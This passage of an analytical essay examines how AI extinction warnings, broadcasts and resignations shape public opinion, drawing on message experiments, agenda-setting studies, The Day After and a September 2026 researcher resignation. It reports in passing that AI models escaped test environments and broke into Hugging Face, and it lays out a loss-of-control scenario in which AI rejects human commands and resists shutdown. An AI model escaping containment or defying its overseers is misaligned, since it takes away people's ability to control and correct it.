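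This method is good at ranking messages, but one message has to come last even if they all work. It can't show that an extinction message leaves people unmoved, let alone that it is "counterproductive", as the paper suggests a campaign built on catastrophe might be. The method also relies on people knowing what would get them to act. The paper's focus groups cast some doubt on this, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

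The explanation based on fear of death is the weakest of the three. According to the paper, the AI story that most gripped the public was about teenagers killing themselves, even though it was a very harsh reminder of death. The story fits the third explanation well, because parents could imagine it happening to their own children. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms applies to AI.

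Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It planned to show different groups different AI harms and see who would sign a petition or join a campaign, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

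The index is presumably relative, since its top item scores exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the real differences could be fairly small. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break that number down by harm. Even so, extinction came last in two countries under two quite different methods. The results differ on what came first, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test any messages about the environment.

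This doesn't necessarily contradict Hoes and Gilardi. Their readers became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, while the British participants were less inclined to do something about it than about electricity and water. Both results fit the gap between concern and priority in The Argument's poll.

Events since the paper came out mostly support it. By mid-2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organizing against data centers, according to the LessWrong post. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February. A petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. In Britain, Robert Pownall's petition *Hold a UK-wide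 public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* passed 10,000 signatures within three days of opening in October 2026 and had nearly 29,000 by late November.

The Coxon resignation is the main evidence against the paper's view. It was an extinction warning with very little about jobs or children, and it got more attention than almost any earlier AI story. The psychology described in the paper would not have predicted that, though the attention doesn't show that the warning mobilized people.

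Even if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about what moves people to act, that action may not reduce the risk that worries them most, an AI catastrophe. They argue that rules prompted by suicides linked to chatbots, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability, would also help prevent a catastrophe. The LessWrong post cites a British precedent, the Online Safety Act, which followed the death of a girl named Molly Russell and has since expanded to cover AI chatbots. But a chatbot company can comply with an age limit without anyone checking whether its models resist being shut down, and a county that blocks a data center may only move it to the next county. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could get no further than such measures, and the post calls the overlap between small rules and big ones its "least proven claim".

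A campaign may be able to warn about both present harms and future catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which American conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The script started with jobs, data centers and harm to children before turning to catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed rules whether or not catastrophe worried them, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect, but the future dangers came across as conjecture. In the second round, the script described the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

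The break-in is a concrete story about loss of control. So extinction messages may be weak less because of their subject than because they don't describe something that has already happened. If so, some of the 2025 results are already out of date, because campaigners then had few real incidents to describe.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises against stories of inevitable harm. The institute tested its messages on 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. It aimed to build support for AI that reduces bias, so its advice may not apply to messages about extinction.

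### Who gives the warning, in what form, and for how long it works

The ideal experiment on trust would randomly attribute the same warning to Amodei, Hinton or Coxon and compare how much people believed each version. No one seems to have published such an experiment on existential risk, even though people often argue about whether executives are believable.

The Engagious focus groups come closest. The first script told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men with the break-in and did much better. This suggests that incidents persuade conservatives more than chief executives do, but the consultancy also changed other parts of the script, held the rounds weeks apart and had no control group. Its summary gives no scores. It also didn't test a scientist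 or a former employee, so the results don't show whether conservatives were rejecting these particular men or anyone who makes predictions.

There is slightly more evidence on video. In the study of Americans and Dutch people, videos raised awareness more than articles did, by 4.8% on average. But the videos and articles also differed in content, which could explain the difference. On other subjects, video hasn't shown much of an advantage. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) found that an AI-generated video did less well against text than the researchers had expected. Nobody seems to have tested a documentary about AI by randomly assigning people to watch it. Trippenbach and colleagues list documentaries that raised the profile of other issues, including *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish*, but none about AI.

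Nobody has measured how long these effects last, either. All the studies above questioned people in the same session or straight after the event. *Paper Summary* notes that in other research about half of such an effect tends to persist. If that held for AI, the rise of nearly seven points in people's estimates of extinction risk would shrink to about three and a half. A follow-up survey a month later would be cheap and would fill the most obvious gap in this research.

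### Why a broadcast does less

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on persuasion by AI relies on "enforced exposure". The experiments above do too. People can choose not to watch a television programme, and this alone greatly reduces its total effect. If an interview were as persuasive as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, it would raise viewers' ratings by a quarter of a point out of five. If one adult in thirty watched it, the national average would rise by less than a hundredth of a point, which is too little for any poll to detect.

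The people who do watch aren't typical either. Those who choose a programme about the dangers of AI are likely to be worried already, like the audience at Harvard, and those who find the subject silly or depressing will change the channel. The experiments average over both groups. They also require more attention than television does. Hou and colleagues excluded readers who failed a test on the text, while a television audience may include people who were making dinner and missed the part about shutdown.

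People who hear a warning at home also hear competing views. For example, CBS featured Jensen Huang soon after Amodei called for a slowdown. Participants in an experiment usually hear only one side before they answer.

Experiments can also miss some of what broadcasting does. People in a survey see one warning, but a big story reaches them repeatedly, in clips, headlines and arguments at work. If it leads other newsrooms to cover AI, it can also affect people who never saw the original interview. And by 2024 many participants must have already come across the idea that AI might destroy humanity, so the experiments measure the effect of one more warning, which may be smaller than the effect of the first one they heard.

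Researchers could get much closer to the real effect of a broadcast without forcing anyone to watch. They could remind a random half of a survey panel that a documentary about AI is on that evening, then question both halves a month later. The results would take into account that some people would ignore the reminder and others would stop paying attention halfway through.

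## What television has done to public opinion on other subjects

No published study seems to have measured whether a television interview about AI can start a national conversation. The evidence is much better on other subjects, including defense, pollution and nuclear war. It mostly shows that news coverage can change what people discuss and consider important, but rarely changes what they want done.

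### What to think about

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) tested this idea during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who hadn't firmly decided how to vote. Each voter named the two or three main problems the government should work on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers coded the campaign news in nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town, then compared how much attention each issue got from the news and from the voters.

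The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was lower for some individual sources, such as 0.63 for major stories on CBS.

But a correlation can't show which came first. Editors may cover what their readers already care about, or a war may worry both editors and readers. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their figures didn't prove the news had set voters' priorities. In a later review, McCombs reported that most such comparisons give correlations of at least 0.5, which makes coincidence unlikely but still doesn't establish the cause.

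In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) got around the problem by editing the news themselves. In November 1980 they paid people in New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to come to an office at Yale on six consecutive days. On the first day, the participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On the next four, they watched what they thought was the previous evening's network news. For one group, the researchers had inserted a total of about 18 minutes of old stories about weaknesses in America's defenses. The other group saw no defense stories. Everyone rated the problems again a day after the last newscast.

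Defense rose from sixth place to second among the 13 people who saw the extra stories, and stayed where it was among the other 15. Participants chatted during the broadcasts and paid only sporadic attention, much as people do at home, and none said they suspected the real purpose.

In a second experiment three months later, stories about pollution moved the issue from fifth place to second, and stories about defense moved that issue from sixth to fourth. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants had already given inflation 18.5 points out of 20, which left almost no room for it to rise. AI has plenty of room to rise, since only 6% of voters in The Argument's mid-2026 poll put it among their top two issues.

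The extra stories also changed how viewers judged President Carter. People who had watched a lot of news about a problem gave his handling of it more weight in their overall opinion of him, an effect called priming. Heavy coverage of AI might similarly lead voters to judge a president partly on AI policy, even if their opinions of AI didn't change.

These groups were tiny, but the researchers went on to run 14 experiments with more than 1,000 participants, according to *Which comes first, TV news or public views?*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters* (1987). The book reports that issues with extended national coverage became more important to viewers. The main difficulty in applying this finding to AI is that the amount of coverage differs. The people in New Haven saw the same problem on the news several evenings in a row, while someone who watched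 Amodei on *60 Minutes* may have heard nothing more about AI that week.

### News in randomly chosen weeks

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran the most convincing experiment outside a laboratory. They persuaded real news outlets to let chance decide when certain stories came out. It took nearly five years to win the outlets' trust and run the study, partly because the outlets were competitors and rarely shared private data. In all, 48 mostly small outlets took part, 33 of them in the main experiments. Each experiment went like this:

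1. The researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs.
2. Two to five outlets volunteered to work together and agreed on a narrower subject within that area. Each planned an article on it.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly assigned the articles to one of them.
4. The outlets published in the assigned week, usually on the Tuesday, and promoted the articles as they normally would. In the other week they carried on as usual.
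5. The researchers compared how many Twitter posts Americans wrote about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

The researchers randomized weeks rather than people because anyone in the country might read an article or hear about it from a friend, so they couldn't be sure that any group had missed the news in a given week.

The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. About three extra articles increased discussion of the policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, Americans wrote roughly 13,166 additional posts. The researchers report this as a 62.7% increase, but they compare a week of extra posts with one average day's total. Compared with the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day.

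The extra posts came partly from more people joining in, as the number taking part rose by 23.9% on the first day. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. So a few articles in small publications can get more people discussing a subject, at least briefly.

The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the discussion by 2.3 percentage points in the direction they favored. If half of the posts about immigration had supported looser rules, articles on that side would have raised the share to a little over 52%. King and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean anyone changed their mind. People who already agreed with the articles may have been more likely to speak up.

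Whether this effect is large depends on the comparison. It was about a hundredth of the Twitter reaction to a new episode of *Scandal*, a popular television drama, but the outlets were small. In an informal look at bigger outlets, the researchers found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day after *The New York Times* reported on fracking and drinking water. They picked out that single story afterward, so it is only weak evidence of what a large outlet can do.

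A CBS interview reaches far more people than most of these outlets did, and might have a bigger effect. But AI wasn't one of the 11 policy areas, and most of the chosen weeks were quiet. An interview about superintelligence in the last week of an election campaign would face much more competition. Twitter users also weren't typical Americans, and posting about an issue is not the same as ranking it first when voting.

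King and another team later tested opinions directly in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025). About 15,000 visitors to Focus Online, a large German news site, agreed to join an unspecified experiment and saw a copy of the site's homepage that the researchers controlled. Some saw a true item, for example that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row. Others saw a false version in which crime had risen, which the researchers corrected afterward.

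Of those who saw the true item about crime, 68.5% answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark and had about the same opinion of facial recognition in public places. Items about the economy, renewable energy and the gender pay gap also had large effects on knowledge and almost none on attitudes or policy preferences.

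Readers saw only one item and answered immediately, so months of coverage might have a larger effect. Some questions were only loosely connected to the news, since a national statistic gives a woman who is afraid of her own street little reason to feel safer. Still, the results suggest that a viewer could learn from television that AI models broke into Hugging Face and not change her mind about regulation.

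### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, slowly die of radiation sickness. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The film drew 62% of the American households watching television at that hour.

The argument about the film had started weeks before it aired. Activists who wanted to freeze the number of nuclear weapons got hold of advance copies, organized viewing parties and trained local members to give interviews. One of them boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives called the film propaganda and worried that it would cause hysteria. According to Overpeck, the controversy helped bring in tens of millions more viewers than expected.

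ABC followed the film with *Viewpoint*, a live 90-minute discussion. Secretary of State George Shultz spoke first, so the government could answer the film within minutes, in front of many of the same viewers. He said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable and why the United States had a policy of deterrence. The panel included Henry Kissinger, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. Kissinger complained that the film encouraged the country to "make policies by scaring ourselves to death". Members of the studio audience then asked calm, well-informed questions, and several had taken notes.

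Two studies surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, and at first their findings seem to disagree. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast and found that the film didn't transform views of nuclear war or the arms race. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterward, and found substantial changes.

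| What the researchers measured | Change after the film | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of nuclear war (how much it was on people's minds) | Up | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to take part in antinuclear activities | Up, especially among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Belief that one's own political actions could help prevent war | Down | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Expected chance of surviving a nuclear war | Down | Schofield and Pavelchak |
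| Views on arms and nuclear war | Not transformed | Crossen and colleagues |
| Support for President Reagan | Up | Crossen and colleagues |

Both can be right, because they mostly measured different things. The film made people think about nuclear war and feel worse about it, but didn't change which policy they preferred, perhaps partly because many of them already agreed with the activists. By 1982, polls had found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, which left few people to convert, much as concern about inflation had little room to rise in the Yale experiment. Support for AI rules was similarly high in 2026, when 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted companies to meet safety standards. A broadcast could do more to raise the priority people give AI than to increase support for rules most of them already want.

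The rise in support for Reagan surprised the researchers, who call it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. People often support their president when the country seems to be in danger. A frightening film about AI might likewise lead viewers to trust whoever is already in charge.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who hadn't watched. The researchers think the publicity and controversy affected everyone. That is plausible, and if so, comparing viewers with non-viewers could miss much of a broadcast's effect. But the changes among non-viewers also make the cause less certain, because they could have come from other frightening news that autumn, including the planned deployment of American missiles in West Germany.

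People became more willing to act while losing confidence that acting would help, which is a little odd. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) discusses a 1986 study of high school seniors that might explain why this matters. The study separated concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from despair, meaning a belief that annihilation was likely and humanity probably wouldn't survive. Students with more concern tended to be more interested in politics and more inclined to take part, while those with more despair tended to be less so. *The Day After* may have increased both, and a film about AI could too, particularly since most Americans already expect companies to build superhuman AI whatever the public wants.

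The intentions don't seem to have led to much. Crossen and colleagues also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found that the film had not mobilized a new movement. There were local events, such as a candlelight vigil in Lawrence that drew more than 500 people. Six months later, one high school senior told *The New York Times* that the film had influenced how they would vote. Another student called it a "flop" that his friends had soon tired of discussing.

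*The Day After* also came after public fear had peaked. Powell found that Americans' expectation of imminent nuclear war was highest in 1982, the year hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. The film is therefore good evidence that television can expand a public discussion already under way, but weak evidence that it can start one.

### Did it change Reagan's mind?

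The boldest claims about *The Day After* concern its effect on Ronald Reagan. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) features David Craig, a television producer and professor whose book on the film is subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War". Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) argues that Reagan's viewing of the film was one of several events in autumn 1983 that led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy.

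Reagan's memoirs provide some direct evidence for this. He wrote that the film "left me greatly depressed" and more determined to prevent a nuclear war. He had no obvious reason to invent this, since many of his supporters had attacked the film.

Reagan's actions at the time fit the claim less well. Two days after the broadcast, he said that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know" and that his policies already did as much as anyone could to prevent war. Overpeck reports that Reagan ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile defense he had announced eight months earlier, and still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. More than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union returned to arms talks. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

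A change in Reagan's thinking could have taken longer to show, but a longer delay leaves room for more explanations other than the film. In September, a Soviet warning system had mistaken a computer glitch for an American attack. In November, Soviet forces had gone on alert because of Able Archer, a NATO exercise. Military History Now also says that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that his staff helped to hide it. If so, the film may have strengthened his existing belief rather than converted him.

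Reagan also saw the film at a private screening. Any effect on him is evidence that a film can move a president, but it is little evidence of what happens when 100 million other people watch it. Someone who wanted to influence a president about AI in the same way could arrange a private screening without a broadcast.

Some retellings have embellished the story. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology, told an interviewer that Reagan wrote about being depressed "for several weeks", according to a transcript on The Singju Post. The memoir passage that Overpeck quotes gives no length of time. On the center's podcast, Harris called the film the most watched television event in human history, but the last episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* had drawn a larger audience, nearly 106 million viewers, earlier the same year.

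### Trying it again with AI

Harris was promoting *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary in which he appears. He says *The Day After* inspired it. In the film, the director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks people who build AI and people who fear it what kind of world his child will live in. In *The AI Doc Opens Friday*, the Center for Humane Technology urged readers to take friends, family and co-workers to see it, and then join a campaign called the Human Movement. This resembles the viewing parties of 1983.

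*The AI Doc* drew a far smaller audience in cinemas than *The Day After* did on television. The Numbers lists the film's American box office as $1,271,825, about half of it from the opening weekend. If tickets cost around $12, roughly 100,000 people saw it in cinemas, or one for every thousand who watched *The Day After*. Rotten Tomatoes lists a cinema release on 27 March 2026 and a streaming release on 14 April. Streaming could have added many more viewers, though there seem to be no public figures. Those viewers would have watched on different evenings, with no discussion afterward that everyone saw.

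Few programmes could now repeat what ABC did, even with a better film. In 1983 most Americans had only a few channels, so someone with no interest in nuclear war might have watched because little else was on. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to reach "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun* to come on", meaning a viewer who had sat down to watch a light comedy. Today that viewer could easily find a comedy to watch instead.

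Clips on social platforms make up for some of this. King and colleagues found that a few small outlets could increase online discussion without a mass audience if they published on the same subject at the same time. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that people tend to avoid unfamiliar news outlets, but that when they do see the coverage, it influences them about as much as coverage from established outlets. A clip in someone's feed gets around that avoidance, and it can reach people long after the broadcast, as clips did during the television coverage of September 2026.

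A clip usually leaves out the reply. Viewers who kept watching ABC after the film in 1983 heard Shultz and Kissinger respond to it. Someone who sees a thirty-second clip of Amodei may never see Jensen Huang's answer, or the rest of what Amodei said. That might make a clip both more frightening than a full programme and easier to dismiss.

The biggest difference is that people shared a picture of nuclear war. Reagan and the activists disagreed about how to prevent it, but both thought it would be horrible, and viewers in Kansas knew there were missile silos nearby. The film didn't have to argue that the weapons existed or could kill people, whereas *The AI Doc* has to spend much of its time on whether the danger is real. Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* describes a contrast between the rosiest and bleakest expectations, and Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we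 can survive an uncertain AI future* warns of "a bit of whiplash" between them. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reports that when Sam Altman calmly said on screen that he was expecting a child and wasn't scared, the festival audience half laughed and half gasped.

That is probably a fairer way to present a disputed risk than a drama that shows only the worst outcome, but it gives viewers less to agree on afterward and less idea of what to do. Three weeks before *The Day After*, Sagan described in *Parade* magazine how smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. He asked readers to write to both Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the magazine offered to deliver the letters. As Powell points out, a letter was a small remedy for so large a danger, but readers at least knew whom to write to.

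## The September 2026 resignation and its effects

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he warned of existential risk but, unlike Sagan, gave the public no instructions. His warning had about 142 million views on X within roughly 36 hours, and members of Congress from both parties responded to it. If reaching many people is enough for such a warning to shift public opinion, this one should have done so.

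### From a post to a national story

Coxon announced his resignation on X on a Tuesday night. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview that day, and the paper published a story alongside his post.

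Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

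By Wednesday afternoon the story had reached Congress. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, Axios reported. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators the following week. Most of these politicians already held these views, and Sanders, for instance, had previously proposed banning superintelligence. More surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails.

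The reaction also reached Britain, where a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development, according to Lichtenberg. A few days later, Amodei went on CBS to ask for a slowdown.

The story also reached people who don't normally follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. On Wednesday afternoon the Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site in Humboldt County, California, polled its readers under the headline *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026).

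### What Coxon knew and what he gave up

Coxon had spent about three years in AI research, but only the last four months at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that Coxon did three years of research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which a reader could easily take to mean three years at each. The Humboldt site called him a leading AI researcher, and Axios called him a "low-level Anthropic employee". He was certainly junior to Hubinger, but he had helped train some of OpenAI's most advanced models, so he knew from experience how companies build such systems.

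Coxon's short stay also cost him money. Anthropic's employees must work there for six months before they own their shares, and he left two months too early, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the charge of marketing better than anything a chief executive could say.

Coxon's resignation doesn't fully rule out a financial motive, because he kept his equity in OpenAI. But someone who wanted to get rich from hype would probably have stayed another two months. Amrith Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter who had interviewed him, told television viewers that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". That was slightly wrong, since Coxon could still profit if extinction warnings raise the value of AI companies, as some critics believe, or lose money if they lead to a slowdown.

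Coxon wrote in his post that neither company was "acting responsibly", but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He said he was worried about the future, when pressure to race would force companies to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. The two statements are consistent if he thinks the race itself is irresponsible, however careful each company is. Ramkumar's account supports this reading. He said Coxon had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and concluded within months that no company could do this safely.

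The post's central claim is about what people in the industry believe. Coxon couldn't prove it alone, but Hubinger and Marks could help because they were reporting their own beliefs and those of their colleagues. In their replies, neither explained how an extinction would happen. Axios told readers that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

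Some of the coverage also merged two different forecasts. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's 10% covered the next ten years, to 2036. Axios summarized the researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and the PBS presenter Geoff Bennett attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon. Someone who heard both could conclude that Coxon gave humanity a one-in-ten chance of dying by 2030, a more precise claim than any in his post.

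### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg counted at least four similar resignations or mass statements since 2023 that came before Coxon's, although Axios called the warnings from inside the companies more than unprecedented. Lichtenberg described Jan Leike's 2024 post as "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Coxon's got more than 20 times as many views. It also got more than 100 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's, which came from the same company as Coxon's only seven months earlier. At least part of a gap that large must be due to something other than the basic message.

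| Warning | What it said | Views on X | Opposition to data centers | Companies had disclosed AI break-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Barely existed | No |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Just becoming a majority | No |
| Open letter, July 2026 | The government should support tools for pacing AI | – | Majority | Yes |
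| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 150 million in two days | Majority | Yes |

Lichtenberg's main explanation is the backlash against data centers, which he thinks had prepared the audience. Three separate trackers show public opinion turning in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Governors of both parties who had welcomed the industry were trying to restrict it.

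This explains the speed of the political response better than it explains the views. Politicians had already learned that attacking AI companies was popular. But in a March Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of people who opposed a local data center named electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so some opponents may also have feared superintelligence. Still, concern about electricity bills doesn't readily explain why people would share a post about human extinction, particularly X users in countries where data centers were less of an issue.

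Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems. Forlini (2026) thinks this gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue (*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). That is plausible, but most people in the Engagious focus groups that summer had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had probably prepared journalists and members of Congress more than the general public.

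The July letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when most Americans already opposed having a data center nearby, yet it didn't become nearly as big a national story as the resignation. So the two explanations, an angry public and a recent incident, weren't enough to produce a story of that size in July.

The letter was cautious and never mentioned extinction, while Coxon wrote in his post that everyone might soon be dead, and had quit his job over it. The line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike, a complaint about one company's priorities, is also much milder than Coxon's post. Coxon's bluntness probably explains a good part of the post's reach.

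Ramkumar thought it mattered that Coxon's colleagues backed him rather than distancing themselves. Without Hubinger's reply, an editor could have dismissed Coxon as a junior employee who had barely started. The reply's influence is hard to test because it helped the post spread, but Hubinger may have replied partly because the post was already spreading. Nobody has published hour-by-hour figures that would separate the two effects.

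Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade fits the way attention grew. Bennett quoted the post's view count near the start of his program, and nearly every article gave an updated figure. Each report of the post's popularity gave the next newsroom a reason to cover it. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* concluded that the week stood out for the scale of the reaction and the seniority of the people who echoed Coxon, rather than for the argument itself.

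Lichtenberg also mentions a related idea, the information cascade. After enough people have visibly endorsed something, later observers may reasonably copy the crowd instead of using their own judgment, because the crowd seems to know more. This would be a bad way to learn about superintelligence. If a million people share a post because others did, their agreement adds no information beyond what the first few had.

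But both theories are about what people come to believe, and views only show what appeared on their screens. The figures are good evidence of a cascade of attention but can't show a cascade of belief, since someone who opened the post to laugh at it counts as much as someone who lay awake afterward. Some reports also treated views as people. Huamani, for example, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight.

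A post can spread widely for trivial reasons, such as the hour it goes up or which large accounts happen to share it first. Because Coxon's was the only one of about five warnings to take off, it's impossible to say how much luck was involved. Most likely, conditions in September made it much easier for some warning to break through, and luck helped decide that it would be his.

### What television added

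Television was late to the story, which had more than 70 million views by the time *PBS News Hour* opened with it on Wednesday evening. Agenda-setting describes this poorly, since the editors were responding to existing public interest. But the story wasn't purely online, because Coxon had arranged coverage in a national newspaper from the start and gave more interviews the same day.

Television's main contribution was explanation. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a segment of about seven minutes, Bennett told viewers that nobody was describing a chatbot "out to kill everybody". Ramkumar then went through the argument:

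1. AI systems learn to train and improve themselves, perhaps within a couple of years.
2. They become much more powerful, and what happens next gets very hard to predict.
3. In some scenarios, they learn to reject human commands.
4. They gain control of things like drone swarms or robots.
5. They decide that they don't need humans to achieve their objectives.

He added that people in the field assign probabilities to these outcomes and don't necessarily think the worst one is likely. The account is compressed and leaves out why a system would reject commands, but it is much closer to a real explanation of loss of control than the blackmail story on *60 Minutes* the year before. Ramkumar also described the attack on Hugging Face, so some viewers probably learned about the break-in because of Coxon.

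CBS News interviewed Coxon himself and chose a very different emphasis. Its article, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), was summarized with his remark that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". The comparison gives viewers something familiar to picture, but it also makes it easy for anyone who thinks the idea is silly to keep thinking so. Coxon seems to have been aware of the problem, since he told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly".

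PBS gave viewers less help in judging whether the danger was real. Bennett raised the suspicion that the warnings serve the industry's interests, and Ramkumar summarized David Sacks's argument about regulatory capture, but the segment included no skeptic to make the case. Ramkumar said the risks were becoming "undeniable", even to people who call Coxon a doomer, and Bennett agreed. That was true of the break-ins, which had happened, but not of extinction, which plenty of people were denying that week. The segment ended with Bennett thanking Ramkumar for "all this doom and gloom with a smile", and both laughed.

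Nobody seems to have measured how many people first heard of Coxon on television, or whether those viewers understood the warning better than people who had only seen the post. The claim that television made the story clearer is therefore based only on what broadcasters said.

### Did it change public opinion?

A poll taken after the resignation can't show an effect on its own. The Express Tribune reported the mid-September Politico poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which suggests that the warnings influenced the result. But without an earlier poll that asked the same question, there is no way to know whether the share who saw at least a moderate risk, 63%, had risen or fallen since August. The same goes for the CBS News poll published two days later.

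Comparing answers to different questions is even more misleading. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI. In September, 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The seven-point difference doesn't show that concern fell after the most widely seen extinction warning in history, because the second question is about a much narrower and more extreme danger.

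That leaves very few usable comparisons. The table lists those in which a pollster seems to have asked the same question before and after 8 September.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Oppose an AI data center in their community (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) | +7 |
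| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | +19 |
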